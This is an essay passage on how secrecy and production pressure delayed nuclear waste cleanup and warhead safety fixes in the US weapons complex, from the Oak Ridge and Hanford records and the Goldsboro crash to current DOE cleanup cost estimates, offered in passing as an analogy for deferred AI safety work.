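The rule nearly caused a disaster at Oak Ridge during the war. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled being sent there from Los Alamos because the staff enriching uranium did not know how it could start a chain reaction by accident. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily, so an amount that is safe when dry can be dangerous in solution. The Army had wanted to give the plant safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not "obey a bunch of rules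 unless they understand how it works" (quoted in Chemjobber, 2013, *Process Wednesday*, a blog about industrial chemistry). The officials gave way after he told them that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff were fully informed.

No equally clear case exists for waste. The storage sites followed different standards, but the AEC's laboratories had chosen to work separately, so secrecy may have had little to do with the differences. In the early 1980s, William Lawless, a DOE engineer, wrote an unclassified report criticising some of Savannah River's methods of storing nuclear waste. His superiors kept it out of routine circulation by deciding not to make it final. The Christian Science Monitor's *DOE and its own nuclear waste* (1984) reports his former superior's explanation that the information was too old and that the contractor had already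 adopted several of the recommendations. Lawless replied that experts outside DOE never got the chance to check the report.

Compartmentalization also made the cleanup harder. An engineer treating old waste has to know which process it came from and what later operators added to it. In 1996 the U.S. Department of Energy identified a narrow focus on single steps as an obstacle, because people who understand only one step can create new waste while dealing with the old.

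### Lawsuits and public opinion

Some of the secrecy had legal and public relations motives unrelated to the Soviet Union. On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC instructed H. A. Fidler, who handled declassification at Oak Ridge, to withhold and classify as "secret" any document that mentioned human experiments and could lead to lawsuits or have an "adverse effect on public opinion". Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) printed the instructions when Clinton's committee made them public. For decades before that, officials had said that they were only protecting national security.

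According to the notes to ACHRE's report, Fidler's staff applied the instruction even to routine checks on plant workers who might have received too much radiation, until another colonel told them that it meant only deliberate experiments. Until at least April 1949, the AEC's insurance and public relations officials read medical research before its release. Deseret News' *Smoking gun targets radiation tests* (1994) quotes a 1948 memo in which officials objected to publishing one study because unions could use it to demand hazard pay and it might put "a powerful weapon in the hands of a plaintiff's attorney".

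The AEC's ethical rules gave it another reason to hide the experiments. In 1947 it told researchers that an experiment on a patient needed a reasonable hope of benefit and the patient's informed consent. It then used these conditions to decide which experiments to declassify. Doctors had already injected plutonium into hospital patients without meeting either condition, so those experiments stayed secret, as the Department of Energy's *DOE Openness* explains.

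Officials thought similarly about environmental hazards. In September 1947 the AEC's acting medical adviser proposed restricting every document that gave information about known public health hazards. Two years later the Army began testing radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material, in the Utah desert. Joseph Hamilton, who chaired the safety panel, thought the danger was slight but worried that uranium prospectors with Geiger counters would find the contamination and draw attention to it. He later suggested announcing the tests, but defence officials refused.

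A 1951 presidential order limited classification to matters of national security, but officials still withheld embarrassing facts by informal means. According to ACHRE, officials reportedly still cited public relations in the early 1970s as a reason to keep details of the plutonium injections secret.

### How much had to be secret?

The United States had good reasons to hide some of what Hanford did. The Green Run is evidence of this, because if American analysts hoped to work out Soviet plutonium production from gases in the air, Soviet analysts could hope to work out Hanford's from measurements of the Columbia River. In 1948, the Department of Defense objected to a public pamphlet on radioactive waste because it described how Hanford reduced its emissions, which could have helped the Soviets hide their own plants. The AEC published the pamphlet the following year without specific numbers.

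But a government can keep the purpose or method of an activity secret and still warn people that it may be dangerous. ACHRE drew this distinction and pointed to the bomb tests, where the weapon designs were secret but the government often warned the public about the hazard. Hanford could have advised people to eat less fish from certain parts of the river without publishing its measurements. The advice would have revealed something, but much less than the figures officials were worried about.

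The need for secrecy also fades. In 1945 a committee on declassification advised General Groves that disclosure would serve the nation in the long run, by which it meant years, not decades. The AEC had no reliable way to act on this advice. Information that began as secret usually stayed secret until somebody asked for it, and the agencies often failed to keep records that people who had been exposed would later need.

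### How the records came out

The first big disclosure concerned mercury. From 1955 to 1963 Y-12 used enormous quantities of it to separate lithium for hydrogen bombs, and much of it escaped. In 1977 the contractor, Union Carbide, put the amount lost or unaccounted for at about 2.4 million pounds, in a report that the government marked "business confidential", according to Salem Press. A local newspaper, The Appalachian Observer, then asked for the figures under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many federal records. DOE released a declassified version on 17 May 1983, twenty years after the process had stopped. (Its later estimate of the amount released was much lower, 700,000 pounds, as Nartker (2014), in *At Oak Ridge*, reported.)

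The mercury reached workers as well as streams. In the 1950s some workers breathed mercury vapour at up to thirty times the health standard, according to Southern Changes' *The Risks at Oak Ridge*. The plant monitored workers for mercury and rotated them away from the process, as a history published by Y-12 (2012) points out. The same history defends the secrecy, arguing that people who were not there cannot know why the facts seemed so vital to national security. That is a fair caution about the 1950s, but it is less convincing for 1977, when the process had been closed for 14 years and the mercury was still in the creek.

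In September 1983 two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued DOE over Y-12, and Tennessee joined them. They relied on the Clean Water Act and the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, the main federal law on hazardous waste. The 1976 law covered federal sites, except where applying it would be inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act.

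DOE claimed that this exception covered all of Y-12. It argued that the Atomic Energy Act barred state regulation, gave DOE the power to set safety standards, and protected nuclear secrets that the waste law would force it to disclose. Taylor rejected all three arguments. Y-12 already had to obey state and local rules under other environmental laws, and DOE's power to set standards was not exclusive. DOE had offered no evidence that a waste permit would reveal anything about weapons. If one ever did, DOE could ask the president for an exemption, which it had apparently not done. While the case was pending, even the Department of Justice had written an opinion arguing for exemptions from particular requirements rather than a blanket one.

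DOE also lost on water pollution, where it had argued that Y-12's permit for some discharges made all of its discharges legal.

The victory in *LEAF v. Hodel* was limited. The judge ordered DOE to apply for permits but imposed no fine or injunction, partly because Y-12 was essential to national defence and DOE had begun to reduce the harm. He also left purely nuclear waste under DOE's control. But the Office of Technology Assessment found that most of the radioactive waste buried across the complex was mixed with hazardous chemicals. Over the following years, DOE had to accept that the EPA and the states could regulate much of its cleanup.

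Requests for documents brought out information about other sites. In 1981 the Environmental Policy Institute asked for records from the waste tanks at Savannah River, and by 1986 the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER) had more than 14,000 summaries of accidents, spills, exposures and equipment failures to analyse. DOE and its contractor still kept the monthly technical reports and more detailed measurements secret. In Ohio, residents near Fernald asked Senator John Glenn to visit in 1985. He found their concerns justified and had GAO examine the rest of the complex.

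In 1986, DOE released historical documents describing four decades of discharges from Hanford to the air and the river. Members of a local group, the Hanford Education Action League, went through them with journalists from Spokane. The reporter Karen Dorn Steele wrote about the Green Run and the much larger routine releases, and her stories stunned the public, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Environmental Studies*. That same year, DOE ordered a study of the doses people nearby had received.

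### How deferred safety work stopped production

By 1988 the plants were failing. In July GAO told Congress that repairing, modernising and cleaning up the complex could cost $100 billion to $130 billion. In *Dealing With Major Problem Areas in the Nuclear Defense Complex* (1988), GAO criticised DOE's report on corrective actions for mostly listing normal operating needs and leaving out waste disposal and the decontamination of old buildings. GAO also called for independent oversight.

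A few weeks later, operators at Savannah River tried to restart the P-reactor, which made material for weapons. On one attempt the reactor produced an unexpected surge of neutrons, which the operators stopped within minutes by reinserting the control rods. Inspectors found that the operators had neither understood what was happening nor followed procedures, Physics Today reported that November. The operators had also failed to tell their managers or DOE about an earlier problem until the reactor shut itself down, according to GAO's *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-Reactor at Savannah River* (1988). DOE closed the reactor on 17 August.

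GAO's head, Charles Bowsher, gave the fullest official account in testimony to the House Budget Committee on 8 February 1989, drawing on more than 50 GAO reports and testimonies since 1981. He said DOE's own studies also found that it had emphasised production at the expense of safety and the environment. Capital investment to maintain many key parts of the complex had averaged less than 2 percent, compared with the 4 to 7 percent normal in industry. If these are annual shares of plant value, a $1 billion facility was getting less than $20 million a year when a private owner would have spent $40 million to $70 million. Some equipment was so obsolete that spare parts were almost impossible to find.

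In *Dealing With Enormous Problems in the Nuclear Weapons Complex*, Bowsher (1989) also reported that groundwater and soil contamination at some sites was hundreds to thousands of times above standards. At Y-12 and elsewhere it had spread beyond the site boundary, and some places might never be clean again. At Savannah River there were serious doubts about the reactors' emergency cooling, and DOE still needed to examine the reactor tanks for cracks. DOE relied too heavily on its contractors to supervise themselves.

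As a result, the country could no longer make nuclear material for weapons. All the production reactors at Savannah River and Hanford were idle, as was an important plutonium building at Rocky Flats. Bowsher called the ability to produce such material "virtually nonexistent". Production had stopped because officials had put off safety work for four decades to keep the plants running.

The end of the Cold War did not cause this halt. In January 1989 DOE sent Congress a plan that gave top priority to two new production reactors, and the government also wanted to restart the old ones. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1990) describes a plan to restart three of them between September 1990 and March 1991. In November 1991, Physics Today's *Severe Accident Scenarios at Issue in DOE Plan to Restart Reactor* reported that DOE still only hoped to restart one by the end of that year. The delay mattered for tritium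 because half of it decays in about 12 years, so weapons need fresh supplies. Plutonium lasts far longer, and critics of the restart argued that the country needed no new material. A similar halt in 1955 would have been much more serious for the arsenal.

The waste in Hanford's soil mostly harmed other people and later budgets, and the plants could keep running despite it. But worn-out equipment and unsafe reactors threatened the plants themselves, and DOE failed to avoid that danger even though it had a strong interest of its own in doing so.

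Contamination at Rocky Flats led FBI and EPA agents to search the plant on 6 June 1989 for evidence of environmental crimes. Five years earlier, DOE, which owned the plant, had argued in court that the hazardous waste law did not apply to a weapons plant. DOE replaced the contractor at Rocky Flats, Rockwell International, later in 1989, and in 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty and agreed to pay an $18.5 million fine. Rocky Flats shipped its last plutonium trigger to the assembly plant in Texas in December 1989, though its workers expected production to resume.

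Even then, DOE proposed to spend more on modernisation than on cleanup. Its budget request for 1990 included $1.3 billion for modernisation and $315 million for environmental cleanup, which it expected to cost $40 billion to $70 billion in total. At that rate, the cleanup would have taken 127 to 222 years.

### Would the debt have built up without secrecy?

James Watkins, who became Secretary of Energy in 1989, blamed the contamination on "a 40-year culture cloaked in secrecy" and devoted to production. This explanation seems incomplete, because many chemical companies and other manufacturers also polluted heavily before the 1970s without the protection of the Atomic Energy Act. The Office of Technology Assessment found that many of the problems at the weapons sites resembled those at private factories, whose owners had been struggling with waste since Congress passed the hazardous waste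 laws of the 1970s and 1980s.

Secrecy therefore better explains how long the weapons complex put off the work than why it put it off at all. For chemical waste, the extra delay was roughly a decade. Congress passed the hazardous waste law in 1976, DOE resisted it until 1984, and by 1991 little cleanup had taken place. The delay was longer for radioactive waste, because DOE was still regulating much of its own in 1991. The low spending on maintenance is harder to blame on secrecy, since Congress approved the budgets every year.

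Information was not always enough to bring change. Hanford went on using single-shell tanks and soil disposal after the public hearings of 1959. Disclosure brought results much faster in the 1980s, when only six years passed between the release of the mercury figures and the raid on Rocky Flats. By then, residents who learned about a leak could sue the government under laws that had not existed in 1959. The plants were also older, and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had made people more nervous about reactors. The lawsuits could hardly have begun without disclosure, but it is hard to say how much disclosure would have achieved on its own.

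Secrecy also made the deferred cleanup harder, because people who had been misled for decades did not believe what DOE told them about it. In 1991 the Office of Technology Assessment listed DOE's lack of credibility among the main problems holding the work back. Some of the distrust was well founded. In 1993 GAO counted 13 deliberate releases of radiation, and DOE and the Department of Defense found many more when they searched their files again. In 1996 DOE still had a backlog of secret documents that would have made a stack three miles high.

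## Was the safety of the weapons themselves deferred as well?

The safety of the weapons was deferred too. From 1974 on, engineers warned the government that many American bombs and warheads might not behave safely in a fire or a crash, and in 1990 about half the stockpile still lacked the remedy. Warhead safety is a closer parallel to an unsafe AI model than nuclear waste is, because it concerns the product itself rather than a by-product. No American weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident, so the main consequence of the delay was longer exposure to that risk. Historians still disagree about how close the worst accidents came to disaster.

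### Always and never

A nuclear weapon has to explode whenever its owners order it to, and at no other time. Wellerstein (2013) points out in *The final switch* that these requirements can conflict. A bomb stored in pieces is safe but slow to use. A safety switch blocks stray electrical signals, but it is one more part that can fail and leave the weapon a dud. Engineers call this conflict the always/never problem, as Weaver, who works at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*.

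In the late 1950s Sandia wanted to fit missile warheads with switches that would close only when they sensed the motion of a real flight. The Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable. Air Force officers objected to Sandia's name for the devices, "goofproofers", saying that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that obtains declassified records.

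### From removable to sealed cores

The first atomic bombs avoided most of the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion because crews kept the plutonium or uranium core apart from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use. The United States had five accidents with nuclear weapons in 1950 and more than another 30 accidents and incidents by 1960, but Weaver writes that the early ones carried no risk of a nuclear explosion.

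In the late 1950s designers began sealing the core inside the weapon at the factory. Sealed weapons were ready at once, and crews no longer had to handle the nuclear material. But the military gave up an effective safety measure, keeping the core separate, and relied instead on switches and similar devices to prevent an accident from causing a nuclear explosion. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) recounts that the Joint Chiefs of Staff called that risk a "negligible factor" in 1958. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC, worried that even if only the conventional explosive went off in a crash, it would scatter plutonium and might force an evacuation.

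A 1959 Sandia study was more frank than the Joint Chiefs, calling safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" and accepting that useful weapons required some compromise on safety. Defence planners had already tried to determine what risk of an accidental explosion the public would accept, using major natural disasters as a guide. According to Weaver, one study recommended a limit of one accidental hydrogen bomb explosion in 100,000 years, but one accidental atomic bomb explosion in 125 years. The atomic bomb limit would have allowed about a 21 percent chance of an accidental explosion over three decades.

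Designers could do more about accidents that set off the conventional explosive. This explosive has to squeeze the core evenly from all sides, so a blast that starts in one place, as it might in a crash, should ruin the weapon without causing a nuclear explosion. A weapon with this property is called one-point safe. *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, an extract from a review by three physicists for Congress (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), gives the standard, which dates from 1968. If the explosive detonates at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above that of four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. The warhead's basic design has to ensure this without relying on a separate safety device.

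Wellerstein notes that some American designs were not one-point safe. One-point safety also does not protect against the bomb's own firing system sending its normal signal, because the explosive then goes off as intended.

### How close did Goldsboro come?

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out the safety pins of one bomb. The bomb then went through its normal sequence. Its parachute opened, its batteries came on, and it sent a firing signal when it hit the ground. A switch still set to "safe" stopped the signal. A programme to remove the cords that had pulled the pins was already under way but had not reached these bombs.

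In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety specialist at Sandia, wrote that one simple low-voltage switch had "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". Sandia engineers later said in an internal film, which Wellerstein published, that switches of this type had operated by accident about 30 other times. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, told colleagues two years after the crash that a nuclear explosion had been averted only because two wires failed to cross.

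Other historians think this exaggerates the danger. Maggelet (2013), in *Goldsboro 19 steps away from detonation*, calls the alarm "unfounded hysteria". He argues that the switch could turn to "arm" only if two crew members sent it power from the aircraft at a particular voltage for a particular time. *Brush with Catastrophe?* concludes that the incident was very dangerous, but that the bomb could not have fired because nobody had thrown the arming switch in the cockpit and the breakup did not trigger it.

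Everyone agrees that the switch was on "safe" and that it worked, but they disagree about how easily the crash could have changed its setting. The second bomb is evidence against Maggelet's view, because its switch turned to the "armed" position on impact without any signal from the crew. But the same impact broke the switch's contacts, and this bomb had not completed the rest of its sequence, so it was not close to exploding. The 30 or so earlier failures show that the switch was unreliable, but estimating the odds for that night would require knowing how often such a switch had held in a comparable crash. Jones's judgement that the bomb was not safe enough for its job seems sound even if a nuclear explosion was unlikely.

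### Palomares and Thule

The B-52 at Goldsboro was on airborne alert, a programme that kept armed bombers flying around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Two more crashes in this programme caused the kind of harm Strauss had predicted. In January 1966 a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain. According to Weaver, the conventional explosive in two of the bombs went off when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium, though the National Security Archive puts the number at three. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation, and did not recover a bomb that had fallen into the sea until April.

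In January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the ice near Thule, Greenland. Fire destroyed all four of its bombs, and crews removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water. The Pentagon ended airborne alert the day after the crash. Arms Control Wonk (2013) points out that this was seven years after Goldsboro, although grounding the armed bombers had never required a new invention.

Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, and there is no good evidence that either came as close to one as the first Goldsboro bomb did. *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, a 1990 report by the weapons physicist Kidder, called the nuclear safety record perfect. But a clean record over so few accidents is weak evidence of safety. If each accident had a one in ten chance of causing a nuclear explosion, there would still be about a 4 percent chance of 30 accidents without one. Many of the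 recorded accidents also involved bombs with no core inside, so they provide no evidence about the safety of sealed weapons.

### Coded locks and fail-safe design

Sealed weapons were also easier for a thief, an ally or a rogue officer to use. The Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (October 1961) examined this danger along with accidents. It recommended that nobody have access to a weapon alone and that weapons have controls requiring a code. These coded locks, called permissive action links, were first fitted to weapons overseas. They help prevent unauthorized use but do little to protect a weapon in a fire. The Navy never fully adopted coded locks for its submarines. In 1990 Drell and colleagues found that a submarine crew needed an outside order to launch its missiles but did not need an outside code to physically unlock them.

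Protection against accidents took longer. In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic weapons, required the chance of a faulty component causing a nuclear explosion to be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in any accident. These limits were much stricter than those of the 1950s. At those limits, normal storage and handling of 10,000 weapons would carry a total chance of one in 100,000, and 30 accidents would add about three in 100,000.

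Sandia set up a new safety department at about the same time, and its engineers soon found that they could not show whether existing weapons met the limits. When they burned and crushed components, the parts failed in ways nobody could predict. Charred circuit boards could short-circuit, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. By 1972 Sandia had developed a different approach, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, or ENDS. Weaver describes its main principles:

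- **Isolation:** a barrier keeps outside electricity away from the parts that set off the explosive.
- **Incompatibility:** the gates in the barrier, called strong links, open only to signals or conditions that an accident is very unlikely to imitate.
- **Inoperability:** a part that the weapon needs in order to fire, called a weak link, fails early in a fire, so the weapon is dead before the heat can break down the barrier.
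- **Independence:** no single event should defeat more than one of the protections.

Engineers cannot show directly by testing that a switch fails only once in a million accidents, but they can show that a strong link fails less than once in a thousand. Using two such links meets the one-in-a-million target if they fail independently, which is hard to guarantee when one fire heats both.

Until 1972, the gap existed partly because the problem was unsolved. The research could probably have started sooner, since Sandia's 1961 report had already listed isolating the detonators as a principle. After 1972, the country had a solution and was choosing when to use it.

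### How long the fixes waited

The first opposition to retrofitting older weapons came from inside Sandia. Robert Peurifoy, who ran its weapon development, concluded in 1973 that the older bombs on alert aircraft were a serious risk and proposed fitting them with the new system. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes how the laboratory's top managers responded in February 1974. Two vice presidents argued successfully against the proposal, saying that a retrofit would imply that Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones anyway, and that the money should go to more challenging research.

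Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, went to Washington instead. In a letter of 15 November 1974, Fowler asked the government to retire or retrofit seven types of weapon and replace four others by 1985. Until then, he wanted it to keep such weapons on alert only for missions that national security absolutely required. Stevens, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia for decades, calls the response "mostly delaying actions". When two senior officials visited Sandia and saw the burned circuit boards, they reacted angrily.

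A joint study of the whole stockpile followed in 1975 and 1976. It found that nobody could predict how some weapons would behave in an accident, and officials decided to do more studies and make improvements gradually. Sandia drew up a schedule of retrofits, which reached the Pentagon in September 1978. In March 1979 the Pentagon endorsed the goal in principle, but it accepted only two retrofits, asked for more study of ten weapons and wanted to exclude 17. It also said retrofits must not interfere with making new weapons.

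The longest dispute concerned the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on runway alert. Its warhead had no ENDS, and engineers feared that a fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber, could scatter plutonium or cause a nuclear explosion. In February 1988 Peurifoy asked the Department of Energy to arrange a briefing for the senior council on nuclear weapons but got no reply. That July, a review panel warned that the potential for an accident would remain "unacceptably high" until officials resolved the issue.

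Outside attention helped get the missile taken off alert. Senator John Glenn heard Peurifoy's briefing while visiting New Mexico in April 1989 and asked whether the Secretary of Energy had heard it. In May 1990 The Washington Post reported that the missile was still on alert. Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney took it off in June, more than 15 years after Fowler's letter.

Congress had by then asked Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes to review the whole stockpile. The Drell panel reported in December 1990 that 52 percent of the weapons had ENDS, which had been available for new weapons since 1977. Only 25 percent had insensitive high explosive, a conventional explosive that is much less likely to go off in a crash and had been in the stockpile since 1979. New computer models also showed that some warheads were more likely to explode accidentally than experts had believed. In its full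 report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (House Armed Services Committee, 1990), the panel expressed concern that officials had left serious issues unattended for at least a decade after learning of them.

### The case for waiting

The military objected mainly on grounds of reliability, readiness and cost. Commanders feared that extra safety devices would produce duds or slow a response. In 1959 General Thomas Power, who led the nuclear bomber force, wrote of finding "a point of balance" between safety and quick reaction. Those fears were reasonable for an untested device but less so by the 1980s, when the Pentagon was putting ENDS into its newest weapons and evidently trusted it to work.

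The military could bypass a safety device for the sake of readiness even after engineers had installed it. In 1977 an improved version of the B61 bomb had most of the latest safety features, but the aging F-4 fighter lacked the wiring to operate them all in flight. The Air Force therefore had Sandia add a switch that bypassed one of the bomb's two main safety components, and proposed leaving the bypass on throughout ground alert. Sandia objected that F-4s had had at least five stray-voltage incidents in four years, one of which had operated a safety component in a bomb. The proposal went through anyway, and Stevens writes that one reason for not pressing the disagreement was that the F-4 would soon be retired.

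In 1983 the Navy chose conventional high explosive for the warhead of its Trident II missile because the safer, insensitive type is heavier and bulkier for the same energy. According to Drell's panel, using the insensitive type would have meant carrying seven warheads instead of eight, losing perhaps 10 percent of the missile's range, or accepting somewhat smaller explosions. The Navy considered the safety benefit minor because it handled the missiles in isolated places. The panel wanted a new review because experts had since become less certain about the risk of a loading accident, but it did not say the Navy was wrong.

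Cost is the best argument for having waited. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* argues that a dollar spent on safer warheads bought far less safety than a dollar spent on other federal safety programmes. That may be right for accidents that scatter plutonium, although the Drell panel cited cleanup estimates of more than half a billion dollars for one such accident. The claim is harder to judge for an accidental nuclear explosion, because nobody could measure its probability. Sandia's 1959 study also raised the possibility that an accident might be mistaken for the start of a war, which would make the potential harm vastly larger.

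The panel found no technical reason to delay ENDS, which it called relatively simple and inexpensive. It attributed the delay to a programme that put new weapons first and left old ones unrepaired in the expectation of replacing them. After the Cold War the government retired many of these weapons, and the Los Alamos Study Group credits retirements with much of the later improvement in safety. Waiting saved the cost of retrofitting the retired weapons, but it did not require keeping them on alert, a practice Fowler had asked the government to restrict in 1974.

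## How large did the bill become, and why does it keep growing?

The Department of Energy's environmental liability, its estimate of the cost of the remaining cleanup, was $538.6 billion on 30 September 2025. In 1989 the department expected the whole cleanup to cost $40 billion to $70 billion, and it has spent about $241 billion since then. Inflation explains part of the difference. The early estimates also missed a great deal of work, and contaminated sites cost money every year they stay open.

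### Estimates since 1988

DOE counts the cost in several ways. Its annual accounts give the liability for the whole department, and the Treasury Department's *Note 14. Environmental and Disposal Liabilities* includes that figure in the federal government's accounts. DOE's cleanup office separately estimates the cost of the 15 sites where it still works, and Hanford is large enough to have its own report. GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, follows all of these. Its recent reports include *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (March 2026), on costs and schedules, and *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (July 2026), on lessons from other countries.

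| Date | Estimate ($ billion) | Made by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1989 | 100 to 155 | GAO | Repairing, modernising and cleaning up the complex |
| 1989 | 40 to 70 | DOE | Cleanup alone |
| 1995 | about 230 | DOE | Cleanup over 75 years, in 1995 dollars |
| 1996 | about 227 | DOE | The same programme, revised |
| 2016 | 107 | DOE | Remaining work at Hanford |
| 2019 | 323 to 677 | DOE | Remaining work at Hanford |
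| 2022 | 300 to 640 | DOE | Remaining work at Hanford |
| Fiscal 2022 | 520 | DOE | Environmental liability of the whole department |
| Fiscal 2024 | 544.5 | DOE | Environmental liability of the whole department |
| 2025 | 364 to 589.4 | DOE | Remaining work at Hanford |
| Fiscal 2025 | 538.6 | DOE | Environmental liability of the whole department |
| April 2026 | 641 to 840 | DOE | The cleanup office's mission to 2100, probably including past spending |

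Consumer prices in 2025 were about 2.6 times their 1989 level, so DOE's first estimate comes to roughly $105 billion to $180 billion in 2025 dollars. Even after this adjustment, the estimate was far too low, since DOE has already spent more and most of the bill remains. GAO's early range comes to $260 billion to $400 billion, but it also included new and repaired production plants.

The fairest long-term comparison is between DOE's 1995 estimate, about $485 billion in 2025 dollars, and the cleanup office's share of the 2025 liability, which GAO puts at a little over $419 billion. The balance fell by about $65 billion in thirty years, while the office spent more than $200 billion, or roughly three dollars for every dollar of reduction. This ratio is rough because DOE changed its methods and its list of sites during that period.

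Hanford's estimate at least tripled between 2016 and 2019, although the site had produced no plutonium for decades and the volume of waste in its tanks had hardly changed. The increase must have come almost entirely from new assumptions about how long the work would take and what it would involve. Since 2019 the low end of the estimate has risen and the high end has fallen, narrowing the range by about a third.

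### Why the totals disagree

The top of DOE's 2025 range for Hanford is higher than DOE's liability for the entire department. The liability is a single number because federal accounting rules require an agency to record a cleanup cost when it will probably have to pay and can reasonably estimate the amount. A range can also include what cleanup would cost if several things went wrong.

According to the Treasury Department, the liability also excludes the cost of cleaning up sites where no feasible method exists, although it includes the cost of monitoring them. It covers monitoring after closure only for the next 75 years, plus any later work DOE can reasonably estimate. Some of the worst contamination therefore adds little to the total because nobody knows a feasible way to remove it, and the recorded liability could rise if someone invented one.

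It is unclear whether the newest range, $641 billion to $840 billion, includes past spending. GAO's November 2026 blog post, *Does Nuclear Waste Cleanup Really have a 'Not in My Backyard' Problem?*, describes it as an "additional" cost on top of past spending. GAO's July report calls it the cost of completing the mission, which could mean either. The range more likely includes past spending, because subtracting the $241 billion already spent leaves $400 billion to $599 billion. That fits both the cleanup office's $419 billion liability and its 2025 statement that the remaining work would cost more than half a trillion dollars. The office's estimates for individual sites also include past costs.

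DOE could not support $39.1 billion of its 2024 liability estimate. For 2025, its auditor, the accounting firm KPMG, found $66.1 billion of unsupported or inaccurate estimates, about an eighth of the total. KPMG gave a qualified opinion, meaning that it accepted the accounts except for this part. The Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* links the problems to Hanford, Savannah River, the New Mexico waste repository, and the office that manages two old uranium enrichment plants at Portsmouth, Ohio, and Paducah, Kentucky. KPMG could not get enough evidence to judge parts of the Portsmouth and Paducah estimates, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025).

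The reported liability fell by $5.9 billion between 2024 and 2025. The amount in doubt is eleven times that, so the fall is very weak evidence that the actual liability is shrinking.

### The bill beside the cost of the weapons

*Atomic Audit* (1998), a Brookings Institution study edited by Stephen Schwartz, estimated that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 dollars. Only $165.5 billion went toward producing nuclear materials. Most of the rest paid for bombers, missiles, submarines and the systems that controlled them or defended against an attack.

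Prices roughly doubled between 1996 and 2025, so these totals come to about $11.3 trillion and $340 billion in 2025 dollars. DOE's liability is just under 5 percent of the first total but 1.6 times the second. Adding the $241 billion already spent brings the cleanup cost to about $780 billion, or 2.3 times what the materials cost to produce. This comparison somewhat overstates the cost of weapons waste, because the liability also covers nuclear energy research and buildings still in use. It also understates past spending, because the $241 billion isn't adjusted for inflation.

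Paying for safer production at the time would have been a small addition to the country's spending on a vast programme. It would have looked much larger to the AEC's production managers, because their plants accounted for only about 3 percent of the spending but most of the contamination.

Nobody can cleanly separate the original cost of safe disposal from the cost added by delay, because nobody in 1945 could price a permanent way to dispose of the waste. One small part of the original cost is known. Hanford saved $28 million to $44 million by discharging tank waste instead of storing it, which equals $375 million to $590 million in 2025 dollars, or six to nine weeks of the site's 2026 budget. If Hanford had stored the waste, DOE would still have had to pay to treat it later.

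### The latest increases

GAO's March report separates construction projects, which have an end date, from continuing operations such as treating waste, demolishing buildings and cleaning groundwater. Operations took 85 percent of the cleanup office's 2025 budget. For the 11 large operations that GAO had examined in 2022, the estimated cost had risen by about $75 billion. Hanford's tank waste accounted for $68 billion of the increase. That operation is now expected to cost $177 billion and end in 2079, ten years later than before.

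DOE officials told GAO that they had known about the increases and had already reported them to Congress in other estimates, but that the office's data did not yet include them. They also expect the Hanford figure to fall when it reflects a 2024 settlement with regulators. Part of the $75 billion therefore reflects late bookkeeping. But the bookkeeping is itself a problem, because for six of the 13 operations in the 2026 review, headquarters and the sites gave GAO different current estimates, and headquarters officials could not always explain why.

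Smaller projects have done better. Six of the construction projects that GAO examined in 2022 have since finished, five of them early and under budget. The five included concrete storage units at Savannah River and the demolition of an enrichment building in Ohio. The sixth, the demolition of Hanford's Plutonium Finishing Plant, cost $204 million instead of $73 million and finished more than three years late. DOE seems able to control costs when it knows what it is dealing with and has done similar work before.

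### Unknown conditions and undecided remedies

Cleanup crews often find unexpected conditions. At Oak Ridge, DOE is building a plant to remove mercury from the water leaving Y-12, more than sixty years after the site stopped using mercury to process lithium. The bedrock was deeper than expected in places, so engineers had to redesign part of the plant. Safety problems and accidents under the first contractor delayed the project further. Officials expect the $224 million estimate to rise by at least $100 million.

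The bill also keeps growing because DOE has not decided, or regulators have not agreed, how to clean up many places. GAO found that several estimates assume the cheapest option. These estimates are more likely to go up than down. At West Valley, a former fuel reprocessing plant in New York, the estimate assumes that DOE will close the waste tanks and a burial area in place. Finishing the site could cost between $1.4 billion and $10.6 billion more, depending mostly on whether DOE has to dig up the waste.

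Los Alamos has 17 old landfills that still need cleanup. DOE's estimate assumes it can cover nearly half of them and leave the waste in place, but in 2023 New Mexico proposed that DOE excavate one, which would add hundreds of millions of dollars to the cost. In June 2025 DOE asked to defer work on that landfill because it was associated with facilities still in operation. Los Alamos is still a weapons laboratory, and eighty years after the war, a working site's operations were again a reason to put off cleanup. The state objected, and the dispute was still unresolved in February 2026.

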